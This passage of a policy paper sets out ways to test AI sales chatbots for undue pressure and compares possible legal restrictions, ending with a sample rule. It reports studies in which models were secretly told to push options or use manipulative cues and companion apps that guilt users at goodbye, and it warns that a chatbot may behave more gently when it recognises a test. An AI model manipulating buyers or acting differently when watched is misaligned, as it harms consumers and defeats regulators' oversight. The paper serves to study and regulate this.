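| Exit | Chatbots that accept a "no" and chatbots that persist | Persistence adds sales that people later cancel |
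| Disclosure | Choices before and after learning who paid | People change their minds |
| Vulnerability | People in distress and people who are not | The chat has a larger effect on people in distress |

Every one of these results also has an innocent explanation, so no single test is enough.

### The same claims in a chat and on a page

In the British experiments that found an advantage for conversation, people talked to the chatbot for nine minutes but read a page of only 200 words. Researchers can remove that difference by pairing participants. One person talks to the sales chatbot, and the other reads a page that an editor has made from the chatbot's side of that conversation, with the same claims in about the same number of words. If the people who chat still buy more, extra information cannot be the reason.

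The chat could be more persuasive than the page because it is more relevant, which is one of the benefits Justice Kennedy saw in live selling in *Edenfield*. The page isn't tailored to each reader's questions, so someone worried about late fees may get three paragraphs on credit scores. To allow for this, a third group could write down their questions beforehand and read a page that answers them. If the chat is still more persuasive than that page, the difference probably comes from the exchange itself, such as the speed of the replies or the feeling that someone is waiting.

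*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is the closest large test so far. It reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants exchanged at least five messages with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which had secret instructions to push one option. The rest turned over six cards with arguments that favored one option. On public policy and finance, the chats generally changed more minds than the cards. On health supplements, a model instructed only on which product to favor did worse than the cards at strengthening the preference people already had.

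The researchers suggest that the health cards worked unusually well because they looked like reviews from a focus group. That is plausible, and it shows how much the result depends on the quality of the written version. The cards carried prewritten arguments rather than the claims the model made in conversation, so the study cannot separate the effect of live exchange from the effect of better material.

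### A day to decide

To test the effect of time, researchers can randomly assign half of the people who use the chat and half of those who read the page to decide immediately. The rest decide the next day, after seeing the price and terms again. If the chat produces more sales than the page only when people decide immediately, the extra sales probably come from giving people no time to think. If the chat still produces more sales the next day, persuasion is the better explanation. Some of the difference may fade because people forget what the chatbot told them, so a delay of a day is better than a month.

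A day's wait also lets people compare offers, which researchers often prevent. Salvi and colleagues asked their book shoppers not to look up the books online and barred them from using AI tools. Google DeepMind's researchers did not let participants leave the browser window. These rules make an experiment easier to control, but they remove the chance to compare, which is one of the three parts of the definition. A test for pressure should instead show a rival offer to half of the people who wait.

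In a cheaper version, everyone decides immediately and the researchers contact each buyer the next day. They should ask directly whether she wants to keep the purchase or cancel it at no cost, because surveys of businesses with cooling-off periods suggest that hardly anyone will cancel if buyers have to get in touch themselves.

Suppose a regulator runs this version on a $40 phone warranty. About 10% of the people who bought it after reading a page cancel the next day, and the regulator wants to be able to detect a rise to 15% among those who bought it after a chat. The usual formula for the number of buyers needed in each group is:

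n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.15 and p̄ is their average, 0.125. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 686 buyers per group.

Because the required sample counts only participants who buy, the regulator needs about 2,290 readers and 1,715 chatters if 30% of readers and 40% of chatters buy the warranty. Few experiments on AI persuasion that measured a purchase or a donation were close to that size.

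The results might look like this for every 1,000 people in each group:

| | Page | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the warranty | 300 | 400 |
| Cancel the next day | 30 | 60 |
| Keep it | 270 | 340 |

The chat produces 100 extra sales, and 70 of them remain after a day's reflection. The other 30 are a concern, but they don't by themselves prove pressure. Any pitch that sells to more people will win over more hesitant buyers, who change their minds more often whoever sold to them. The regulator could check this by improving the page until it also sells to 40% of readers. If 15% of those buyers cancel too, the live conversation is not causing the extra cancellations.

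### Letting people avoid the conversation

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012) measured social pressure by giving people a chance to avoid it. Between April and October 2008, the economists DellaVigna, List and Malmendier sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. The fundraisers collected for either a well-known local children's hospital or a North Carolina hurricane research center that few residents had heard of.

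The researchers divided the households into three groups. One group got no warning of the fundraisers' visit. Another found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, announcing the hour of the visit. The last group's flyer also had a box to check if the household did not want to be disturbed, and fundraisers skipped every household that checked it.

The warning should make people who enjoy giving more likely to stay home, and people who give only because refusing is unpleasant more likely to go out or check the box. In the economists' simple model, a person who gives an amount g, less than some acceptable gift gₛ, feels discomfort equal to S × (gₛ − g). The discomfort is greatest for giving nothing, falls with every dollar, and reaches zero at gₛ. It is also zero for anyone who does not open the door. A person who does not care about the charity may therefore give $5 to reduce the awkwardness,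 but would have preferred to miss the visit.

Without a warning, about 41% of households opened the door. The flyer lowered this to about 37%, and the flyer with the box to about 32%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, perhaps because willing donors stayed in while reluctant ones went out. The flyer with the box cut giving by 28% for the hospital and by about 40% for the research center, and almost all of the fall was in gifts of $10 or less. People who avoided the fundraisers could still have given by mail or online, but only one household did.

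The evidence that people avoided the visits is stronger than the evidence that they gave less. The fall in giving is statistically clear when the two charities are combined, but less certain for each one alone. In the raw figures, households with the opt-out box gave to the hospital slightly more often than households without a flyer (7.9% against 6.8%). The fall appears only after the researchers adjust for differences between fundraisers, days and neighborhoods. That adjustment is reasonable because they did not run every version at every stage of the campaign.

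DellaVigna and colleagues then used separate experiments with paid surveys to estimate how much effort people would make to be at home. Combining the two, they put the cost of saying no to the hospital's fundraiser at about $3.80 and to the research center's at about $1.40. By their estimate, half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser. The average visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off and raised 24 cents after costs. These dollar figures depend on the model, so they are less reliable than the count of unopened doors.

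The economists wrote in a 2012 blog post published by Oxford University Press that they expected similar results for telephone fundraising but weaker ones for mail. For an AI call, researchers could text a random half of customers the day before with the hour of the call and a link to decline it. Everyone would also get the same offer in writing. If people decline the call, total sales fall and few of those who declined buy from the written offer, then some of the usual buyers would rather not have had the conversation. For an AI companion, researchers could ask users in the morning whether they want to hear a paid offer that evening. The test is less useful when someone opens a chat to ask about loans, because they have already chosen to talk about them.

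The same design could show whether people find it easier to refuse a machine than a person. Researchers would use AI callers for some customers and human callers for others, and name the kind of caller in the text. If the chance to opt out reduces human callers' sales much more than AI callers' sales, the AI exerts less social pressure.

### Saying no

An exit test measures what happens after a person refuses or says goodbye. Researchers can record how often the chatbot accepts the refusal, how many more times it tries to change the person's mind, and how long the person takes to leave the conversation. For a sales chatbot, the most important number is how many people buy after saying no.

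Some of those people will have changed their minds for good reasons. A customer may turn down a warranty because she thinks it excludes cracked screens, and buy it when she learns that it covers them. So when a customer first says no, the researchers should choose at random whether the chatbot accepts the answer and leaves the offer in writing or keeps trying to make the sale. If persistence brings in many sales that the buyers cancel the next day, it probably worked by pressure.

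Researchers should not rely on people to announce that they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, but most people just stopped typing. An audit that looks only at replies to "goodbye" therefore misses most exits, along with any message the app sends an hour later to bring the user back.

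In the same team's work, a chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say was about as effective at keeping people in the conversation after five minutes as after fifteen. A short test can therefore catch that tactic, though it cannot show what a year of daily conversation would add.

Complaints are a poor substitute for an exit test. People rated the hint about one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to criticize the app to others. A regulator that waited for complaints might therefore never hear about the hint.

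### After learning who paid

In a disclosure test, people learn who paid for the recommendation and can then choose again. The book-shopping experiment included a version of this test. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by about 5 percentage points in each group with a selling chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group.

There was also a fall of 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot described every book neutrally and only listed the sponsored ones first, so most of the 5-point fall occurred without any sales talk. With about 400 people in each group, the remaining 1.8 points are too few to distinguish from chance. The fall therefore doesn't show that the chatbot had pressured those 5% or that they escaped the pressure once they knew the truth.

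These figures cover everyone in a group, including people who picked an unsponsored book. If only people with sponsored books changed their minds, about 12% of them did so after the neutral chat and 8% after the open sales pitch. A measure of sales pressure should not be higher for the chatbot that was not selling.

The simple reading also doesn't easily explain the result for the group that had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout. These people already had the information about who paid, yet their share fell by 5.0 points as well. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. They also note that the final explanation described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. People may have given up their books because they disliked hearing that they had been manipulated, whatever they thought of the book.

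The drop shows that people who shop by chat react more strongly to news of a hidden sponsor than people who search. That is useful evidence about trust and hidden interests, but it does not measure pressure as defined here, because nobody got more time, a chance to compare or an easier exit. For the same reason, the fact that most people who had kept their books still kept them does not rule out pressure. They also could not swap their book for a different one, which a shopper who felt misled would probably want.

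A better test would separate the news of the payment from the accusation. Half of the buyers would read one plain sentence, such as "The publisher paid for this recommendation," and the other half would read an equally short but irrelevant sentence. All of them could then keep the book, take the money or go back to the catalog. The researchers would explain the purpose of the experiment only after the buyers had chosen.

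### People who are easier to press

The same conversation may be harmless for most customers and overwhelming for a few. To test this, researchers measure customers' distress, loneliness or age before the conversation, then compare sales from the chat with sales from a written page within each group. Comparing only chat sales between groups is not enough, because lonely people may also buy more from a written page.

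Testing whether a chat raises cancellations by 5 points more among lonely buyers than among others takes a large sample. Even if half of the buyers are lonely, researchers need roughly four times as many buyers as they would to detect a 5-point rise overall. In the warranty example, they would need about 2,700 per group.

Psychologists have developed scales that could help with the first step, mostly to protect older people from financial exploitation. *A Short Screening Measure of Contextual Vulnerability for Financial Exploitation* (Campbell and Lichtenberg, 2020) describes a 17-item questionnaire about the financial, social and psychological circumstances in which an older adult makes a decision about money. Scores differ between victims of exploitation and other people. *Evaluating the Hebrew version of the financial exploitation vulnerability scale* (Weissberger, Engel and colleagues,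 2026) explains that it makes sense to measure risk as well as past losses because exploitation is fairly rare and many victims do not report it.

Another scale, the LFDSS, concerns one real transaction, so researchers could use it straight after a sale. *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults* (Campbell and Lichtenberg, 2019) tested it on 73 healthy people and 45 with cognitive impairment. As one would expect, the impaired group more often scored above the cutoff for a high-risk decision. But the sample was small, and the result shows that the scale tracks impairment, not that it can detect sales pressure. A longer version is the most thorough of the tools in *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond*, but in the studies reviewed an examiner always administered it, and only to people aged 60 or over.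 None of these scales is designed for lonely younger adults.

The differences may also be modest. *Cognitive Impairment as A Vulnerability for Exploitation* describes a US survey of 4,661 people in which 5.7% of those with serious symptoms of depression had experienced fraud, compared with 3.9% of the rest. A test with a few hundred participants would easily miss a gap of that size.

Results can also differ by country. In Google DeepMind's studies, participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to commit money in the health and policy tasks, even though the conversations strengthened their opinions less. A company therefore learns little about its Indian customers by testing its chatbot on Americans.

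### Coding the transcripts

Experiments show whether a conversation had an effect, and transcripts can show how. Researchers could search the transcripts for the seven signs of excessive persuasion that the California Court of Appeal listed in *Odorizzi*.

| Sign in *Odorizzi* | What to look for in a chat |
|---|---|
| Unusual time | A pitch in the middle of the night or just after bad news |
| Unusual place | A pitch inside a conversation about something else |
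| Demand to finish at once | Repeated requests to sign or pay now |
| Emphasis on the cost of delay | Deadlines, threatened price rises, limited stock |
| Several persuaders | Extra AI characters or supposed colleagues who join in |
| No outside adviser | Discouraging replies when she wants to ask someone |
| No time to consult | Claims that advice would take too long |

Two people should code each transcript separately, without knowing whether the customer bought anything. They also need to decide in advance how many signs make a conversation suspicious, because the court never set a number.

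The *California Undue Influence Screening Tool* (2016), a checklist for social workers who protect vulnerable adults, follows the four factors in the state's elder abuse law. Its items include isolating the person, making repeated requests that benefit the influencer, replacing their usual advisers, and applying pressure during distress or illness. The checklist suits AI companions better than the *Odorizzi* list does because undue influence is often gradual rather than a single event, as Quinn and Heisler stress in their training slides. A coder would have to read months of messages to find gradual influence.

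The checklist has no score or threshold. Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it from focus groups with 33 protective services staff, a trial by 15 staff and interviews with experts. These methods are good for collecting warning signs, but they don't show that the signs identify the right cases. *Susceptibility to Undue Influence* (Herrmann, Whaley and colleagues, 2021) found no study that tested the validity or reliability of this checklist or any other formal tool for assessing undue influence. The checklist can help researchers decide what to look for, but the number of checked boxes is not a measurement of undue influence.

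AI companies have begun to code conversations on a much larger scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* used an AI judge to search the public policy chats for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning others, creating doubt about the person's surroundings, creating doubt about her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers checked the judge against human ratings of 499 replies. The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when they told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

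More manipulative cues did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, the two versions of the model changed people's opinions and behavior about equally often. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change minds, while those that maligned other people were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. Still, a regulator who counted cues could end up penalizing an ineffective chatbot and approving an effective one. Judging by influence alone could also be a mistake, since a chatbot that changes many minds may have used no manipulative cues.

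*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) uses a design that could help separate the effects of different tactics. At every turn, the software randomly offers the chatbot three manipulative tactics, one based on emotion, one on attention and one on social norms. The chatbot uses one of them or none. Because the offers are random, researchers can compare conversations in which a tactic was available with those in which it was not. This gives better evidence of cause than letting the model choose freely, as Salvi's and Google DeepMind's teams did.

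Other tests, including benchmarks such as *CogManip* (2026), score models on manipulative behavior over several turns of conversation without human participants. These tests are cheap enough to repeat after every update, but when software plays the customer, they can't measure whether the model's behavior would affect a real person. The simulated conversations may also be unrealistic. When Google DeepMind's researchers replaced their participants with simulated ones, the model used more manipulative cues than it had with real people.

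Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its tests of its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on its manipulation studies. It has also set an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior in ways that cause severe harm. Pressure to buy a phone warranty would fall far below that threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's persuasion experiments also help little here, because they measure how far opinions move and not whether people would have wanted more time to decide. A chatbot could pass both kinds of test and still push thousands of people into small purchases they regret.

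### Pitfalls

An avoidance test on paid volunteers is almost meaningless, because people who dislike talking to chatbots may never have signed up. The Chicago study didn't have this problem because its fundraisers went to households that had not volunteered for anything. An AI seller could likewise run the test on real customers, since online companies routinely show different versions of a page to different visitors.

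Low stakes are harder to fix. Ethics rules prevent researchers from causing serious losses, so participants usually risk a bonus of a few dollars. Google DeepMind's teams used invented investment funds and food supplements. Someone may give in over $1 because it is not worth an argument, yet resist when a salesman wants $5,000. Or the larger sum may frighten her into trusting whoever sounds confident. Low-stakes experiments cannot show which reaction is more common. Researchers could get closer to an answer by studying real purchases and guaranteeing every buyer a full refund afterward.

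A harmless chatbot that goes through six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Researchers should therefore name the main test before they start. For a rule about live selling, the main test should usually combine the delay test with the comparison between chat and page, because together they show whether the live format produces decisions that do not last.

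Companies control the transcripts, so an outside researcher needs a random sample of all conversations, including those that ended without a sale, and records of the purchases, refusals and cancellations that followed. Without the failed conversations, the researcher cannot calculate how often persistence succeeds. Academic transcripts can also be hard to get. De Freitas and colleagues could not share theirs because of ethics board restrictions.

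Finally, a chatbot may sell more gently during a test. The company could arrange this, much as Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests. A capable model might also recognize a test on its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tracks "stealth and situational awareness," which includes a model's ability to recognize its circumstances. Testers can reduce the risk by using ordinary customer accounts and giving no notice. They should then compare the chatbot's replies with those in a random sample of real sales conversations. If the chatbot accepts every "no" from testers but argues with customers, the test results don't show how much pressure customers face.

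## Choosing a restriction

If tests show that a sales chatbot gets people to buy things they would turn down after a day's thought, a legislature could respond in many ways, from making the company disclose who is paying to banning paid AI persuasion in live conversation. Several governments have already passed laws on chatbots, mainly out of concern about children, suicide and severe manipulation, but few of these laws cover ordinary sales to adults.

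### State chatbot laws

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. A company must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and it must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law exempts bots that only do customer service. It does not restrict advertising or sales, so a companion chatbot could legally recommend a high-interest loan to a user with money troubles under SB 243.

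California enacted SB 1119 in September 2026 with support from OpenAI (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Under the bill text hosted by CalMatters (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from asking children for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Companies must clearly label advertisements to children. An advertisement may respond to an interest in a product that the child has just mentioned, but companies may not use personal information from the chat to target advertisements. The limits on advertising in conversation do not cover recommendations that the user explicitly requests.

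The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a similar provision on purchases. It also requires companies to try to prevent a chatbot from simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to leave, which addresses the clingy responses to goodbyes that researchers found in companion apps. Oregon restricts manipulative engagement techniques too, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

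New York's governor signed a broader law on October 28, 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors, including flattery, emotional appeals, and the use of personal matters that the user revealed in an earlier session. The law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, and a company that does not check ages may not offer these features to adults either. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each. But the law exempts a bot that only provides customer service or product information and cannot discuss anything else, so a shop's chatbot that talks only about shoes could probably still use flattery to sell them to a minor.

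Utah has the strictest limits on selling to adults, but only for chatbots that offer something like therapy. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a mental health chatbot must label advertisements and disclose sponsors. The company may not use what a person says to choose which product to advertise or to adjust the pitch. But it may use what they say to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself, so it could offer a paid upgrade only to users who sound upset.

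| Law | Applies from | Who it mainly protects | Does it cover ordinary sales to adults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, mental health chatbots | May 7, 2025 | All users of these chatbots | Only inside these chatbots |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | All users of companions, with extra duties toward minors | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Minors, though all users get disclosures | No |
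| New York S9051B | January 1, 2027 | Minors | No |
| California SB 1119 | July 1, 2027 (main duties) | Children | No |

Critics mostly complain that such laws are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, said New York's categories raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) calls for testable requirements based on concrete product features. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that an earlier version of New York's bill would deprive minors of useful educational and research tools.

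A rule about selling can avoid some of this vagueness. Judges will disagree about how much praise counts as flattery, but a transcript shows whether a chatbot repeated an offer after the customer said no.

States may also face opposition from the federal government. According to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026), a December 2025 executive order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

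### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and violations could be penalized starting that August, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. Another covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

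The European Commission's guidelines on article 5 are not binding, but courts and regulators will probably consult them. Under them, a company can violate the ban on manipulation without intending to manipulate anyone, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. Personalized advertising is "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines also protect "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but explains the system's objectives, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

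A companion that hides a lender's payment would not fit that description of lawful persuasion, but it would violate article 5 only if significant harm was likely. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harm can be financial, and whether it is significant depends on its severity, its scale, how easily it can be reversed and how vulnerable the people affected are. A ruinous loan to someone in desperate poverty might qualify, but a $40 phone warranty almost certainly would not. The list of vulnerabilities does not include grief or loneliness. For most sales in Europe, the rules on aggressive practices and the right of withdrawal matter more than article 5.

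### Advertising bills, company policies and lawsuits

Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) on August 25. The bill would cover ordinary products and adult customers. It would require companies whose chatbots have more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when payment influences an answer, even if the only effect is to leave out a competitor. Users could ask whether anyone had paid to influence what they were told, and companies would keep a registry of their commercial arrangements.

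The bill targets payments from third parties, so it would hardly affect a lender's chatbot that sells the lender's own loans. It also would not limit how hard a chatbot may sell after making the disclosure. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 98 state chatbot bills, but most of the laws it lists deal with disclosure, minors and self-harm. A Utah bill with rules on advertising within chats is no longer active.

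AI companies also set their own advertising policies. When OpenAI first planned to test advertising in ChatGPT, it said sponsored products would appear at the bottom of conversations and that users under 18 would not see them (Roth, 2026). Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI and six other companies to ask about their plans. Placing an advertisement below the conversation helps protect users because the advertisement cannot respond to their objections. But OpenAI also planned to match advertisements to the chat, and a company can change its policy at any time.

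Regulators can already act against deceptive chatbots under general consumer protection law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI on that basis in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. The Federal Trade Commission has investigated companies' chatbot policies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Neither effort seems likely to settle whether a truthful but relentless sales pitch is illegal.

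### Eight possible rules

The table sets out eight rules, roughly from narrowest to broadest, with the reasons from *Ohralik* that each one answers.

| Rule | Reasons it answers | How a seller could evade it | Help users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the AI, the seller and any payment | Financial interest | Disclose at the start, then talk for an hour | Almost none |
| Stop selling after a refusal | Hard to avoid; demand for an answer | Offer a slightly different product | Corrections when someone refuses by mistake |
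| Wait before payment or signature | Immediate answer; no time to compare; one side only | Take a "reservation fee", or keep selling during the wait | Speed in an emergency |
| Right to cancel | No time to compare; one side only | Make people argue with the chatbot to cancel | Little, though prices may rise |
| Shorter or slower messages | Expert persuader; no time to reflect | Send more messages, or attach a long document | Full explanations |
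| No selling by an adviser or companion | Financial interest; trust in an expert; unsought pitch | Hand the user to a second chatbot | Some good recommendations, and free services that depend on the income |
| No uninvited AI sales calls to people in known distress | Nearly all | Buy lists that don't say why people are on them | News of a claim or a useful service |
| No paid live AI persuasion | All seven | Call the pitch customer information | Answers at any hour, including for people who cannot afford advice |

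### Disclosure and refusal

Disclosure alone is a weak protection, since more than half of the shoppers in the book experiment chose a sponsored book despite "Sponsored" labels. It is still worth requiring because it costs little and obliges companies to keep track of who is paying them. Magaziner's bill usefully requires the disclosure to come with or before the sponsored content, and to stay attached if the user saves or shares the conversation. If a woman sent her brother a loan offer, he would then also see that the lender had paid for it.

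A ban on selling after a refusal would do more. Lawyers' conduct rules and telemarketing rules already forbid contacting people who have asked to be left alone, so companies know how to comply with a similar rule. In the companion experiment, manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting longer, but an exit test would be needed to show whether persistence also increases sales.

The rule has to cover similar products as well as the one the customer refused. Otherwise a lender could withdraw one loan and offer another at a slightly lower rate. The rule should also treat a goodbye as a refusal, because many people leave without answering the offer. Someone who turned down a warranty by mistake can still read the written offer and ask about it.

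Users could also refuse sales talk in advance. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let people switch off pop-ups that encourage extra purchases, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). A similar switch for conversational AI would spare users from saying no in every conversation, although it would matter a great deal whether the switch was on by default.

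### Waiting and cancelling

The main benefit of a wait is that the buyer can hear from someone other than the seller. Wanda Lou Holbert, in her living room, had no time to compare lawyers or ask her mother. The persuasion itself probably would not wear off overnight, since a little over half of the chatbot's effect lasted five weeks in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

That benefit disappears if the chatbot keeps talking to her. The seller should therefore have to send the full terms in writing and then wait, without contacting her about the deal unless she asks a question. The rule also has to cover deposits, because a woman who has paid a $50 "reservation fee" has already made a decision and may go through with the purchase to avoid wasting the money.

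A right to cancel interferes less than a compulsory wait with people who are sure what they want, but businesses report that few customers use it. A right to cancel suits small purchases, where a wait would annoy millions to protect a few. For a loan or a contract with a lawyer, a wait is better because a buyer who does nothing is not bound. Either way, customers should be able to cancel by pressing a button, without having to explain themselves to the system that persuaded them.

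Some purchases can't wait, such as a tow for a stranded driver. But an exception for emergencies is easy to abuse, because a seller can make almost anything sound urgent. The exception should therefore apply only when the customer raises the emergency herself.

### Shorter and slower messages

Limiting both length and speed erased AI's lead over coached debaters, but left it about as persuasive as they were. A rule imposing both limits would make honest explanations much worse without weakening a patient seller much. At the debaters' pace of 54 words every minute and a half, a chatbot would need almost 17 minutes to deliver the 600 words in the leaflet on HPV vaccination. A borrower who asked for a full comparison of two loans would get it in short pieces, which would make the offers harder to compare. A seller, meanwhile, could move its best arguments into a video.

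California's SB 1119 instead limits how long a child may use a companion chatbot. The default is one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change the settings. Time limits may help with dependence, but they don't prevent quick persuasion, since a chatbot can sell a warranty in five minutes.

### Selling by advisers and companions

In the book experiment, the chatbot's sales talk influenced shoppers far more than listing the sponsored books first did. This suggests a way to separate advice from selling. A law could let companies sell labeled advertising space but forbid them to sell the chatbot's endorsement.

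This distinction also helps to define who is covered. A shop's own chatbot can praise the shop's products, because customers know that it represents the shop. A system that offers to help people choose, or to keep them company, encourages them to assume that it is acting in their interest. Nobody has tested how much more an AI companion could sell to someone who has confided in it for a year, so the case for this rule depends more on the law of confidential relationships than on experiments.

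Companies would probably respond by having the companion introduce a friendly "shopping partner" in the same app. The rule should treat the two as one system if the same company controls both and the companion sends users to the partner. It should also limit how companies use what people confide to choose advertisements, as Utah does for mental health chatbots. A model bill from EPIC (2026), a privacy group, would likewise restrict chatbots' use of personal data for manipulative companion-like features.

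People would lose some good recommendations. Someone with a sore back might be glad to hear about a cushion, though the companion could still recommend one if nobody paid for the recommendation. A harder problem is that advertising could keep an assistant free for people who cannot afford a subscription. Labeled advertisements outside the conversation would still bring in income, though probably less.

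### Calls to people in distress, and a general ban

Federal rules already require consent before an AI voice makes a sales call. But if a woman agreed to calls from a lender's "partners" while comparing car insurance in March, her consent still applies after a crash in October. A ban on uninvited calls to people known to be in distress would apply despite that earlier consent. Without experiments on people in distress, support for this rule comes from its resemblance to *Ohralik*.

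"Known" has to include what the company should know. Otherwise, a lender could buy a list of people from crash reports and avoid the ban by saying that it never asked where the names came from. The ban could last 30 days, like Florida's limit on lawyers' letters. The seller could still write to the person, who could then learn about a claim or a service. Hospitals and public agencies could still call, as long as they were not selling anything.

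A general ban on paid live AI persuasion is much harder to justify. It would give a borrower who opens a chat to ask about interest rates the same protection as a patient in traction. Several experiments found that conversation was not clearly more persuasive than static text, so the evidence does not support such a broad rule. The ban would also be easy to evade, because a salesman could read the AI's words aloud. It would do the most harm to people who have no one else to ask late at night.

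### Three cases

A law firm's intake bot usually talks to someone who came to the firm's website. She should be able to get information immediately, including a warning not to sign an insurer's release before getting legal advice. The firm should disclose that the bot is an AI used to find clients, and the bot should stop proposing representation if she declines. The contract should come only after she has spoken to a lawyer, as Oregon's bar recommends, and has had a night to think.

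The wait creates a risk if it applies only to lawyers. An insurance company's AI could call her that same evening and get her to give up her claim for a small sum. The rule should therefore cover agreements to settle or release a claim as well as agreements to hire a lawyer. If a filing deadline is about to pass, she should be able to sign at once and cancel afterward.

A shopping assistant that takes money from sellers needs a different restriction. Its users want to buy something, so a ban on sales talk would defeat the assistant's purpose. The problem is that it appears to compare products on the users' behalf while sellers pay to influence the comparison. It should be allowed to show a labeled advertisement next to its answer, but payment should not affect how it ranks or describes products. A retailer that wants its chatbot to argue for particular products can present it openly as the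 store's salesperson.

In the last case, a companion app responds to a goodbye with "Before you go, you can unlock my voice tonight for half price." Washington's law and SB 1119 might not stop this even if the user were a child, because the offer is cheerful and does not claim that the relationship depends on the purchase. Neither would apply to an adult. The simplest solution is to forbid any offer after the user says goodbye and to keep upgrades on a separate page. Users would lose almost nothing, since they could still buy the voice there.

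### A sample rule

The sample below combines disclosure, a duty to stop, a waiting period for large commitments, and limits on advisers and distress calls. It covers only commercial transactions because states have less room to regulate noncommercial persuasion under *Primus*. The amounts and periods are judgment calls, and a delay test could help revise them. The records clause requires notice because a company that records chats without proper consent may face a wiretap lawsuit, according to JD Supra. The clause also keeps inspectors from seeing most of what people tell an AI companion.

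1. **Who is covered.** This rule applies to any company that uses AI to hold live conversations with consumers, by text or voice, if the AI proposes a transaction or promotes a product. "Transaction" includes a purchase, a loan, an agreement to hire a lawyer, and an agreement to settle or give up a legal claim. An "adviser" is an AI that the company presents as helping or befriending the user. A seller's chatbot is not an adviser if it says at the start that it represents the seller.
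2. **Disclosure.** With or before each proposal, the AI must say that it is an AI, name the seller, and disclose any payment for the recommendation.
3. **Refusal.** After a person declines or says goodbye, the AI must not propose the same or a similar transaction unless the person asks about it. The company may leave the offer in writing.
4. **Time to decide.** For a transaction over $500, a loan, or an agreement about a legal claim, the company must not accept payment or a signature until 24 hours after it sends the full terms. During that time it may only answer the person's questions. If the person raises an emergency or faces a legal deadline, she may agree sooner. She may then cancel within three business days, as may anyone who makes a smaller purchase of $25 or more, without having to talk to the AI.
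5. **Advisers.** Payment must not influence what an adviser says about a product. The company may show labeled advertisements outside the conversation, but must not choose or time them using what the person has said about health, grief, money troubles or relationships. Another AI that the adviser sends the person to counts as part of the adviser.
6. **People in distress.** The company must not use AI to start a sales conversation with someone if it knows, or should know, that the person suffered an injury, a death in the family or an arrest in the past 30 days.
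7. **Records.** The company must tell people that it keeps records. For two years it must keep the AI's instructions, its payment agreements, and its data on purchases, refusals and cancellations. A seller's chatbot must also keep complete conversations, including those that end without a sale. An adviser need keep only the messages that mention a product. The regulator may inspect a random sample with names removed.

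## Whether a restriction would survive a free speech challenge

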